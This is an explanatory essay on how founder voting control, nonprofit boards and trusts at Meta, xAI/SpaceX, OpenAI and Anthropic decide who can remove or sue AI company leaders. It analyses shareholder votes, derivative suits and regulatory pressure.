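# Founder control, nonprofit boards and trusts: how ownership shields AI companies from public criticism or exposes them to it

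## How public criticism reaches the people who run an AI company

A company's ownership rules determine who elects its directors, who can dismiss its chief executive and who can sue either. People outside law firms have more reason to understand these rules at companies that build advanced AI than at most others, because journalists, researchers, campaigners and former employees regularly accuse AI companies of putting people at risk. The leaders can ignore an accusation unless it moves someone who can remove them, sue them or withhold something they need. The people who hold that power differ considerably between Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

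The same criticism can threaten one chief executive's job and not another's, depending on who has the power to remove him. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board could do this because it answered to no shareholders, and although Microsoft was backing OpenAI with billions of dollars, it could not tell the directors what to do (Fortune, 2023). Elon Musk runs xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, as part of his rocket company SpaceX. According to Fortune (2026), only the holders of one class of SpaceX shares can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board. Musk controls those votes, so he cannot be removed without his consent. No public campaign brought about Altman's dismissal, which an independent review attributed to a breakdown in trust, as Stokel-Walker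 (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, and he was back within four days. Still, critics who wanted Altman gone in 2023 could try to persuade a board that had the power to remove him.

### Who can dismiss whom

The shareholders who own a company elect its board of directors, and the board ordinarily appoints the chief executive and can dismiss one. Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, which covers Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company, gives the board the job of managing the business or directing those who do. It also lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove directors, in most cases without giving a reason. Directors cannot remove one another, as a Delaware court restated in a 2010 case described in Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*. Shareholders normally cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone*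 recounts that the same court struck down a bylaw in 2015 that would have let them, because it would keep directors from one of their main tasks. A company that wants its shareholders to have this power must write it into its certificate of incorporation, the founding charter.

Angry shareholders therefore put pressure on the board, which can put pressure on the chief executive, and a company can alter either stage. It may issue supervoting shares, which carry several votes each, usually ten, and leave them with a founder. Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting* describes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and chairman, as the company's "largest and controlling stockholder". Directors who dismissed a founder with voting control could expect the founder to vote them out and replace them. A company may also give one class of shares the right to elect particular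 directors, and in Delaware only that class can then remove those directors without cause. A pension fund could own a third of such a company and have no say in choosing or removing most of its directors.

Directors of an ordinary company work for the company and its shareholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI Group, the commercial company behind ChatGPT, are both PBCs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, gives its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes OpenAI Group as bound to "consider the broader interests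 of all stakeholders".

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status lets directors put safety ahead of profit, but it gives critics very little power to make them do so. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* says that directors owe outsiders no duty on account of the public benefit, so a member of the public cannot hold them to their promise. When directors balance profit against other interests, they satisfy their duties to shareholders and the company if the decision is informed, disinterested and one that some person of sound judgment would approve. The company must report on its progress towards the benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders, unless its charter or bylaws demand more.

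A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors must serve its charitable purpose, and enforcing that duty falls mainly to the state attorney general, the state's chief law officer, because the intended beneficiaries (in OpenAI's case, all of humanity) cannot enforce it themselves. The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the critics at Not For Private Gain, says the attorneys general could in principle step in if the Foundation's directors appointed company directors who undermined the mission, or failed to remove them.

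In a trust, trustees hold property for a purpose or for other people, not for their own gain. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT, "the Trust") holds a special class of stock, Class T, which pays no dividends and exists to elect directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, and an arrangement that keeps them free of any financial interest in the company, so they can offend investors without losing money.

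### From criticism to decision

Between a published criticism and a changed decision there are four steps:

1. A critic publishes something: an investigation, a leaked memo, an open letter, an alarming test of a model.
2. It persuades or alarms someone who has power over the company.
3. That person can vote, sue, dismiss, refuse money or refuse custom.
4. The leader expects this and responds, or does not.

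On 28 April 2026, two advocacy groups, the Anti-Defamation League and JLens, sent Meta's shareholders a memorandum urging them to vote for a report on how the company deals with antisemitism and hate on its platforms (*Proxy Memorandum*, 2026). The proposal won 6.6% of the vote, according to *Meta AGM Results*. That figure is a poor measure of how many investors the groups persuaded because it includes Zuckerberg's votes. He holds more than 61% of the total, so the proposal would have lost even if every other shareholder had backed it.

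EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations critical of OpenAI, had no votes to cast, so it appealed to officials with legal power over the company. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), an article Bracy wrote with Orson Aguilar, credits the coalition with bringing in California's attorney general, who attached binding conditions to OpenAI's restructuring. The coalition then asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share markets, to make OpenAI disclose its governance risks in full before any sale of shares to the public. Bracy is a member of the coalition and has an incentive to rate its influence highly. Whatever its influence, the coalition could appeal to the attorney general because a charity controls OpenAI, whereas Meta's critics have no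 charity regulator to turn to.

Ownership rules govern standing to sue, meaning who may bring a case at all, as well as votes and dismissal. Shareholders who think directors have harmed the company can bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf against its own directors or officers. In a PBC, only holders of at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance between profit and public benefit. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of stock is enough where that is less than 2%. OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion in October 2025, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Shareholders would then need about $10 billion of stock to sue, compared with $2 million if the company were listed. Anthropic moved to the looser rule when it went public in November 2026. This let many more of its investors sue over its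 public mission, though the court must apply a test that is very forgiving to directors.

SpaceX has made it harder for shareholders to sue. National Law Review (2026) describes a rule that sends their securities claims to private arbitration, and a threshold under Texas law that would require a shareholder to hold tens of billions of dollars in stock to bring a derivative suit.

Disclosure duties also depend on ownership, and they matter earlier, because critics need information before they can publish criticism. An unlisted company can keep most of its internal rules private. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed about OpenAI, said it was "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when so little has to be public. On 7 October 2026 the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, was still working out who held which seat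 on Anthropic's board, and had to guess at parts of a trust agreement that the company had not published. Nineteen days later Anthropic filed its prospectus, which listed the voting rights of each class of shares on the cover.

Other pressures depend little on who owns the company. Staff can leave. Altman returned to OpenAI in 2023 after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, though neither group had a vote on the matter. Customers can go elsewhere, and even Musk depends on some large ones. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto* reports that the US government accounts for about a fifth of SpaceX's business. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Anthropic, a direct rival of xAI, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. That is $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.67 billion in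 2025. Governments can fine a company or ban a product. And many leaders care what their friends, their children and the newspapers think of them.

Shareholders without a useful vote still have some influence because they can sell. SpaceX's shares fell more than 20% from their peak within a week in June 2026, and National Law Review lists a backlash over governance among the causes, along with analysts' caution and financial pressure. Although a falling share price does not remove Musk, it makes new capital more expensive, and AI companies need a great deal of it.

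The effect of public criticism on a company's leader is hard to observe because leaders act on what they expect to happen. A chief executive who sees trouble coming may give way before there is a lost vote or a lawsuit, so the absence of either does not prove that a leader is safe. A concession also does not prove that anyone forced it. Zuckerberg or Musk may give critics what they ask for because it is easy, because a large customer complained or because the critics convinced him. The best evidence comes from cases in which a leader plainly wanted one thing and had to accept another.

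### Insulated from whom?

People often call a founder with a majority of the votes "insulated" without saying from whom. Founder shares are ordinarily meant to insulate founders from shareholders. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, describes such structures as protection against short-term shareholder pressure. In the letter about SpaceX that Fortune quoted in 2026, overseers of investment funds complained of "insulation of accountability", by which they mostly meant accountability to shareholders like themselves. No class of shares can insulate a company from public critics, because it can't stop customers, staff and lenders from caring what those critics say. Insulation from the law is usually partial. SpaceX's arbitration rule, for example, binds people who own its stock but doesn't stop a regulator, or a stranger whom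 Grok has harmed, from taking legal action.

Suppose a founder holds 60% of the votes in a listed company that sells an AI tutor to schools. A newspaper reports that the tutor keeps pupils talking past midnight because long sessions bring in more revenue. The pension funds that own most of the other shares call for the founder to resign, and she ignores them. Then school districts cancel their contracts, two of her best engineers leave and the state attorney general opens an investigation. Her votes don't protect her from any of this, because she has the first kind of insulation but neither of the other two.

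Suppose instead that the newspaper convinces her. Fixing the tutor will cost a fifth of the company's revenue for two years, and the same pension funds object. A hired chief executive might lose the job for proposing it. She can go ahead because she has enough votes to ignore demands for profits as well as demands for her resignation. A leader protected from shareholders is freer to act on criticism or dismiss it, so the outcome depends on the leader.

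The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust are attempts to get the useful part of this freedom without relying on one person's character. In both, people who are supposed to care more about the mission than the share price choose directors. Directors with that protection may leave their chief executive more exposed, as OpenAI's did in 2023, so it also matters whom the structure protects.

As of December 2026, a founder, a nonprofit or a trust has the power to choose most of the directors at each of four AI companies. Zuckerberg can elect Meta's whole board. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta* reports that he holds more than 61% of the votes and about 14% of the economic interest. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public that June. Musk elects a majority of SpaceX's directors through his Class B shares and the rest through his majority of the combined vote,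 according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, which may list its shares in 2027, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*. At Anthropic, the Trust has the right to elect four of the seven directors. The general vote fills the other three seats, and the co-founders control that vote because their single Class F share carries 50.1% of it.

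## Supervoting shares and Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta

Supervoting shares give Zuckerberg a larger share of Meta's votes than of its stock, and simple algebra shows how small a stake a founder needs to control a company this way.

### How a small stake becomes a majority

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *e* of a company's shares, and each of those shares carries *k* votes. Everyone else owns the remaining 1 − *e*, with one vote per share. The founder then has *ke* votes for every 1 − *e* that the others have, so the founder's voting power is

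*ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*)

The founder has a majority when *ke* is larger than 1 − *e*, or equivalently when *e* is larger than 1/(*k* + 1). With one vote per share, the founder needs more than half the company. The threshold falls to one eleventh, or about 9.1%, with ten votes per share, and to about 4.8% with twenty.

Meta has two classes of stock. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document that the company sends to shareholders before its annual meeting, there were about 2,196 million Class A shares on 1 April 2026, with one vote each, and 342 million Class B shares, with ten votes each. Zuckerberg held 99.8% of the Class B shares, or about 13.5% of the company. Putting that stake into the formula gives 60.9% of the votes. The figure Meta reports is 60.8%, because a few Class B shares belong to other people. (Campaigners often quote "more than 61%", which is slightly too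 high for 2026.)

BlackRock, the asset manager, reported holding about 158 million Meta shares, nearly half as many as Zuckerberg, but they are all Class A and carry 2.8% of the votes. Zuckerberg could sell almost a third of his shares and still outvote all other shareholders combined, if the shares he sold became ordinary one-vote shares.

Zuckerberg's majority of the votes makes Meta a controlled company, so it can opt out of some stock-exchange rules on independent directors. The board points out that every director except Zuckerberg is independent under those rules, as is every member of its committees. But independence in this sense mostly concerns a director's other ties to the company, and Zuckerberg can still decide alone whether any director stays on the board.

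### Why shareholder proposals lose

Investors can put a proposal on the ballot at a company's annual meeting, and campaigners often use this right to turn public criticism into a vote. At Meta, a proposal that Zuckerberg opposes can get at most 39.2% of the vote, so it cannot pass. Even if one did pass, it might have little effect, because proposals at Meta are generally only requests to the board. The proposal on equal voting, for example, is a request for directors to take "all practicable steps" towards one vote per share over about seven years.

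A rough way to recover what other investors think is to divide the reported support by the votes that the founder does not hold:

independent support = reported support / (1 − founder's voting power)

At the meeting on 27 May 2026, the equal-voting proposal won 26.5% of the vote. If all shares voted and Zuckerberg voted against, about 68% of the independent vote supported it (26.5 divided by the 39.2% of votes that independent shareholders hold).

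The assumption that Zuckerberg voted against equal voting is safe. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the official count as 1,313 million votes for the proposal, 3,648 million against and 8 million abstentions. Zuckerberg has 3,419 million votes, so unless he split them, he must have cast them against it. The same is true of all ten shareholder proposals that year.

The assumption about turnout is wrong because about a fifth of the Class A shares were absent, and brokers holding another 213 million votes did not cast them on these proposals. The totals suggest that Zuckerberg voted all his shares, so he cast 69% of the votes on the equal-voting proposal, although he holds only 61% of the votes that exist. *Meta AGM Results* avoids the problem by subtracting his votes from the official count, which puts independent support at 85.2%. Even if every outside vote that was not cast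 had gone against the proposal, it would have had about 60% of the outside total.

| Proposal, May 2026 | Reported support | Independent support, if all shares had voted | Independent support, among votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 69% | 87.3% |
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 68% | 85.2% |
| Publish results by share class | 20.1% | 51% | 64.7% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 26% | 32.9% |
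| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 17% | 21.3% |
| Report on antisemitism and hate | 6.6% | 17% | 21.3% |
| Report on linking executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | 9% | 11.1% |

Zuckerberg's votes changed the result on three of these proposals, all about shareholder rights. The proposals on AI, hate and child safety would have failed without his votes, because most of the other investors who voted also opposed them. Supervoting shares therefore don't explain those defeats, at least in 2026.

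Investors know that nothing can pass, so fund managers have little reason to study a proposal closely or to annoy the company by backing it. Campaigners also have less reason to spend money on winning people over. We therefore can't tell from these counts how the same investors would vote if their votes could change the result. Still, investors had the same reasons not to back equal voting, and 85% voted for it.

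The child-safety proposal asked only for a report on whether Meta could feasibly link executives' pay to child safety, and the facts supporting it were unusually strong. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of investors that campaigns on social issues, published the supporters' case (ICCR, 2026). On 24 March 2026, two months before the meeting, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for misleading users about safety while sexual predators targeted children on its platforms. Meta faced more than 2,000 other cases. The proposal's supporters held over $800 million of Class A stock, and it received 11.1% of the independent vote.

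Investors may have disliked the proposed remedy, linking pay to child safety, more than they doubted the problem. Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 a year and gets no bonus or new stock awards, so the link would have given his colleagues a reason to act but hardly affected him. Another proposal in ICCR's collection asks Meta to publish targets and measurements that outsiders could use to judge whether its child-safety tools work. That seems to me closer to what a worried investor would want to know, though Zuckerberg's voting majority could defeat it too.

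### The 2025 votes and what Meta did about them

Shareholders also voted on equal voting and on publishing results by share class on 28 May 2025, as Meta (2025) reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The sponsor of the equal-voting proposal, a pension plan at the investment firm NorthStar, put outside support that year at 88%. If turnout was similar to 2026, this corresponds to about 27% of all votes cast. The sponsor's figure for 2024, published by the responsible-investment network PRI, was 84%. The sponsor has an interest in a high number, but its figures are close to the 85% that readers can calculate from the 2026 count.

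Support for the proposal on hate was less steady. An April 2026 memorandum from the Anti-Defamation League and JLens, republished by ICCR (2026), puts independent support, which excludes Zuckerberg's votes, at more than 46% in 2025, equivalent to roughly 14% of all votes cast. A year later, independent support was 21.3%. If the two figures are comparable, the campaign lost more than half its independent support, and Zuckerberg's votes can't explain the fall.

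Meta kept its share structure after the 2025 meeting, and in 2026 the board again advised shareholders to vote against equal voting. Its main argument was that the structure lets directors and managers "focus on the long term". It also cited unnamed studies showing that such structures do not hold companies back, but the research is more mixed than the board's wording suggests. On publishing voting results by class, the board replied that shareholders could already make informed assessments because Meta discloses how many shares Zuckerberg owns. This is true to the extent that shareholders can use that number to do the subtraction above.

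The board's answer on executive pay is harder to defend. Meta holds a vote on pay every three years. In 2026, an investor, John Chevedden, proposed holding one every year, and the board answered that shareholders had approved the three-year interval in 2025. But no interval could have won in 2025 without Zuckerberg's support, so the board was citing his decision as the shareholders' decision. Of the votes cast by other shareholders, 87% went on to support Chevedden's proposal.

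Outside investors also failed to remove a director. John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, won 82.7% of the vote in 2026 and stayed on the board. Without Zuckerberg's votes, he would have had 44.6%, and Peggy Alford, who chairs the committee responsible for governance, would have had 56.3%. A year earlier, Glass Lewis (2025), a firm that advises investors on how to vote, had recommended withholding votes from Alford and Marc Andreessen, partly because the board had failed to carry out a shareholder proposal. Such low support from outside investors would worry the board of a company without a controlling shareholder, but Meta's directors need only Zuckerberg's support.

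The board does pay some attention to investors. Meta reports meeting with more than 50 shareholders, who together hold about 40% of its shares, and lists AI and youth safety among the topics. In 2025 it also set up new committees, one for audit and privacy and another for risk and strategy. These changes may well be sensible, but they do not alter the distribution of votes.

### Zuckerberg on being fired

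In July 2019 Zuckerberg took questions from Facebook employees at two internal meetings. The Verge published parts of the leaked audio on 1 October. The fullest version is *Read the full transcript of Mark Zuckerberg's leaked internal Facebook meetings* (Newton, 2019). One employee asked how he balanced his financial responsibility to shareholders against his moral responsibility to society. Zuckerberg answered that it was "not that hard" because he had voting control, and that without it "there were several points where I would've been fired."

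Zuckerberg's example was from 2006, when Yahoo offered a billion dollars for Facebook. Facebook had 10 million users, while Myspace had 100 million and was growing faster. Zuckerberg, who was 21 or 22, turned the offer down. The board was "super upset", and by his account most of the management team left.

The remark is good evidence of what Zuckerberg believes, because he was talking to his own staff and had no obvious reason to exaggerate how close he had come to losing his job. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened, since he was guessing about other people's decisions thirteen years earlier, after events had proved him right. The pressure he described came from investors and colleagues who wanted to sell, not from public criticism. Facebook was a private company at the time, and the public barely knew about the offer. The story is therefore an example of voting control protecting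 a founder who turned down money, and he gave no example of it protecting him after a scandal.

By 2019, an obvious candidate was the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Journalists had revealed the previous year that the political consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Another employee at the meetings mentioned an attempt by "68 percent of the outside shareholders" to remove Zuckerberg as chairman. If those shareholders had decided the matter, he might have lost that post. But investors can want to remove a chairman without wanting to remove him as chief executive. In 2026, 79.4% of the independent votes cast were for keeping Zuckerberg as a director, so many of the investors who want to end his control apparently still want him on the board.

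Zuckerberg also told the employee that his control attracts criticism. He said people worry about how powerful the company is, and having so much of that power in one person gives them something to "latch on to". The supervoting shares that protect him from shareholders may therefore expose him to more public criticism, and he can't plausibly tell a newspaper or a Senate committee that the board forced a decision on him.

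Zuckerberg had attended hearings in the United States and the European Union over Cambridge Analytica, but saw no sense in going to every country that asked him to and "doesn't have jurisdiction to demand that". He evidently cared more about whether a government could compel him to appear than whether it was displeased with him.

### The chatbot rules of August 2025

In a more recent scandal, Reuters reported on 14 August 2025 that an internal Meta document allowed the company's AI chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The document, which ran to more than 200 pages, set out what the chatbots could acceptably say, and legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said that the examples in question were mistaken and contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters began asking questions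 earlier that month.

The earliest change therefore came before the public knew anything. A reporter's questions were enough, presumably because someone at Meta could imagine the headline.

Officials reacted quickly. On 15 August Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an investigation and demanded documents from Zuckerberg. On 25 August 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies, warning that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children. Four days later Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers or have romantic conversations with them, and that it would limit which AI characters teenagers could use. In September the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection regulator, ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions.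 Meta announced new parental controls in October. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready.

Shareholders had no formal part in this. The 2025 annual meeting was eleven weeks before the report, and Meta had already made its changes by the next one. The May 2026 ballot did include a request for a data protection assessment of Meta's chatbots, which received 21.3% independent support (see table). Large investors may have complained privately, since AI and youth safety both came up in their meetings with the company, but senators, attorneys general and a federal regulator had already complained publicly.

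I think outside pressure works on Meta even though nobody can remove Zuckerberg, but this episode is weaker evidence for that than it looks. Meta gave up almost nothing by deleting a few indefensible passages, and it is hard to imagine Zuckerberg wanting to keep them once they were about to become public. Suspending a product for teenagers is a larger concession, but by then Meta was preparing for the New Mexico trial and could have been responding to the state's lawyers, to the earlier outcry or to its own view of the product. The speed of the first changes does at least show that Meta's leaders care about some kinds of criticism even without a shareholder vote to force them.

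### What voting control doesn't block

Zuckerberg's voting control couldn't spare Meta the cost of the New Mexico verdict, for example, because a state can sue and a jury can decide a case without owning shares. Shareholders can also go to court, and some sued Zuckerberg himself over Cambridge Analytica.

In 2012 Facebook settled with the FTC over its privacy practices and accepted a consent order, a set of binding promises. On 26 March 2018 the FTC announced that it was investigating whether the company had kept them. A month later a shareholder, Karen Sbriglio, filed a derivative suit in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes. Several pension funds, including the California State Teachers' Retirement System (CalSTRS), joined the litigation. The plaintiffs accused Zuckerberg and other directors and officers of failing to make Facebook comply with the order.

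The claim became more serious in 2019, when Facebook paid the FTC $5 billion. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the shareholders argued that directors had agreed to overpay so that Zuckerberg would not have to pay some of the cost himself. They also accused him of insider trading. All the defendants denied wrongdoing.

Zuckerberg's voting majority didn't let him block the derivative suit against him, because a court decides such suits. The claim belongs to the company, so the board would normally choose whether to pursue it, but a board is unlikely to sue the person who elects it. Delaware law therefore lets a shareholder sue on the company's behalf if the court finds that the directors can't judge the claim impartially. In May 2023 the court refused to dismiss the main claims, and it let the insider-trading claim continue against Zuckerberg alone.

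The case was slow, but it gave the shareholders information that no annual meeting would have given them. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement, Compromise, and Release* (2025) records that some of the funds first had to go to trial to inspect the company's records, and won about 34,000 pages. Later they obtained 1.7 million documents and questioned more than two dozen witnesses under oath, including Zuckerberg. Four attempts at mediation failed. The trial began on 16 July 2025, and the two sides settled the next morning, before Zuckerberg had to testify in open court.

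The defendants settled for $190 million, which their liability insurers paid to Meta, as required in a derivative suit. Hals reported for Reuters that the shareholders had once sought $8 billion, and that their lawyers would ask for up to 30% of the settlement plus $4.8 million in expenses. If the court granted all of that, Meta would keep about $128 million. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, so the settlement equaled about eight hours of sales. The court approved the deal on 7 April 2026, according to MLex's *Delaware court approves $190 million Facebook settlement with shareholders* (2026).

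CalSTRS called the settlement the second-largest of a derivative case in Delaware, which suggests that these suits rarely recover large sums. It was a slight punishment for Zuckerberg. He admitted nothing, kept his job and appears to have paid none of it himself, since the insurers covered the payment. A future chief executive who reads about the case probably wouldn't fear going broke, but might worry about years of dealing with lawyers and a day of questioning.

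The settlement did take a little power away from Zuckerberg. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency of the Action, Proposed Settlement of the Action* (2025) says that Meta would end his authority to decide on directors' potential conflicts of interest. Meta also agreed to adopt a code of conduct for directors, report privacy concerns to a board committee every quarter and have its chief legal officer approve executives' plans to sell stock.

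Meta also agreed that the suit had been "a significant factor" in its appointing several new independent directors since 2018. I would treat that with some caution, because the shareholders' lawyers were about to ask the court for a fee and had good reason to want the company to credit them with results. Meta had little reason to refuse once it had settled. But the conflict-of-interest rule is a specific change, and it limits Zuckerberg, which no shareholder vote could have done. The funds got more out of him in eight years of litigation than the equal-voting proposal has, even though the proposal has won more than 80% of the outside vote year after year.

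Shareholder lawsuits may become harder to bring. Insurance Journal reported that Meta was considering moving its legal home out of Delaware, as Tesla did after a Delaware court struck down Musk's pay package. Delaware, worried about losing companies and the fees they pay, overhauled its corporate law in 2025. The panel that drafted the changes included former judges at law firms with links to Musk and Zuckerberg, and one of those firms had worked on the Cambridge Analytica case. Another state could set stricter limits on who may sue, as Texas does for SpaceX. Meta would need shareholder approval to move, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to approve it on his own.

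## Elon Musk's control of xAI, before and after it joined SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a private company, and it had no public shareholders for its first three years, so critics could not count shareholder votes against him as they can against Zuckerberg at Meta. They also had little other information, because a private company in the United States does not usually have to publish its accounts, the risks it knows about or the names of the people who hold its votes. It holds no public annual meeting, so campaigners can't buy a few shares and put a proposal to a vote.

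xAI did name some of its backers when it raised money in 2024, including the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital and Saudi Arabia's Kingdom Holding. It did not publish their voting rights. The best evidence that they couldn't remove Musk is an accounting note in a later document. SpaceX treated both of the mergers that brought xAI into the company as deals "between entities under common control", which in accounting means that the same owner controlled both sides. Musk therefore controlled xAI by March 2025 at the latest. Some investors may have negotiated vetoes over particular decisions, as venture investors often do, but a veto would not have let them dismiss him. They had more influence through their money, because xAI was spending billions of dollars a year on computing.

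Musk originally gave xAI a public duty as well, by incorporating it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. According to The Decoder, Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its social and environmental impact every year and to publish a report. Delaware's default rule for Anthropic and OpenAI is weaker. xAI gave up its benefit status in May 2024 without announcing it, according to state records cited in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. According to Dailymotion's summary of CNBC's reporting, xAI had never published an impact report, and Musk's lawyer was still calling it a public benefit corporation in court papers against OpenAI in May 2025.

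Outsiders probably lost no enforceable rights when xAI dropped a public promise. But a year later Musk's lawyer apparently didn't know the company had dropped it, which suggests that hardly anyone was holding xAI to it.

### Two mergers and a listing

On 28 March 2025 xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk had bought in 2022. The merger gave xAI a large audience for Grok and a constant supply of posts. Musk kept control of xAI, but regulators gained new powers over the company because it now owned a social network. Britain and the European Union both have laws on what social networks must do about illegal content.

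Before SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, paying in shares, an investor worried about Grok could refuse to join xAI's next funding round. Now profit from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, can help cover xAI's losses, and Starlink's customers have little reason to ask where that profit goes. In 2025 the business that runs Starlink had an operating profit of $4.4 billion, while SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion.

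On the other hand, SpaceX needs launch licences, radio spectrum and government contracts, so officials who are angry about Grok now have more to withhold. Probably none of them would delay a launch over Grok, and a court might well intervene if one tried.

Fortune (2026) reported on 11 February that six of xAI's 12 original founders had left, including Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety efforts. Ba thanked Musk when leaving, so his departure is poor evidence of a protest.

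SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Buyers received a long description of the rules that protect Musk, some of which are much stronger than any at Meta.

### SpaceX's rules, one by one

SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, the amended prospectus of 3 June 2026, describes two classes of shares. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Musk holds nearly 92% of Class B. As at Meta, this prevents critics from winning a shareholder vote against him. National Law Review points out that the arrangement has no expiry date.

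Published figures for Musk's voting power differ mainly because he can already vote shares that he hasn't yet earned. SpaceX has awarded him 1.3 billion Class B shares that he keeps only if the company meets certain targets. For a billion of them, it must reach a series of market values and establish a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The rest depend on further market values and on data centres in space.

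The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) gave his share of the votes as roughly 79% in April. investingLive (2026) took the figure of 85.1% from the prospectus that SpaceX filed on 20 May. The amended prospectus has 82.4%. SpaceX's share counts reproduce all three, on different assumptions:

| Musk's share of the votes | Date published | Unearned shares | His 350 million share options | New shares sold in June |
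|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | April 2026 | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| 85.1% | 20 May 2026 | Counted | Counted | Left out |
| 82.4% | 3 June 2026 | Counted | Left out | Counted |

The best figure for Musk's voting power on the day of the listing is 82.4%, because it counts the votes he could cast. These included votes from bonus shares that he had not yet earned and would receive for colonising Mars. Without those shares, he would have had about 78%.

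Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which would be five on a board of nine. Only a vote of Class B can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, a rule more unusual than the ten-vote shares. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard professor who studies corporate governance, told Reuters that the provision "is not common" (*SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, Miami Herald). SpaceX's directors lack the legal power that Meta's directors have to dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, although Zuckerberg could replace Meta's directors soon afterwards. Critics therefore gain little by persuading SpaceX's directors, because a board that fell out with Musk over Grok could only resign or ask him to leave.

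Critics may also find fewer independent directors to persuade. Because SpaceX is a controlled company, it does not have to have a majority of independent directors, and it does not expect to leave pay and nominations entirely to independent directors. Its audit committee must still be fully independent.

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas on 14 February 2024, two weeks after a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay package at Tesla. (Delaware's supreme court reversed that decision in December 2025.) Texas law presumes that directors acted in good faith and were properly informed. A shareholder who sues them must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. Carelessness is not enough, so shareholders who could show only that SpaceX's directors had paid too little attention to Grok would lose.

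SpaceX has also used a 2025 Texas law to restrict shareholder proposals. To put a proposal to a vote, a shareholder or group must own 3% of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price, for at least six months before the meeting. The supporters of the child-safety proposal at Meta held a little over $800 million of stock, so they would have needed more than 60 times as much to meet that threshold. The proposer must also ask for support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18% of the votes, so nobody can meet this condition without asking him.

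The restriction leaves SpaceX's critics with few chances to hold a protest vote. A proposal for equal voting failed at Meta, but the count showed how widely other investors supported it. Critics of SpaceX may still nominate directors without meeting the 3% rule, though Musk's votes decide who wins.

The threshold for a derivative suit is also 3% of the shares. To bring one at SpaceX, Karen Sbriglio, the shareholder who started the Cambridge Analytica case, would have needed the support of other shareholders with $53 billion of stock. SpaceX warns that courts could reject the threshold, but a federal judge has enforced a similar one at another Texas company.

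SpaceX's arbitration rule, which is more complicated than early reports suggested, first sends almost every dispute with shareholders to a Texas state business court. If another court refuses, in a final judgment, to transfer a case there, the case goes to private arbitration. If a court also refuses to allow arbitration, the case goes to a federal court in Houston. Claims under the main federal law on share trading normally belong only in federal court. SpaceX believes shareholders can give up the right to bring them there, but admits that nobody has tested this view. Arbitration would keep evidence and decisions about the company largely out of public view.

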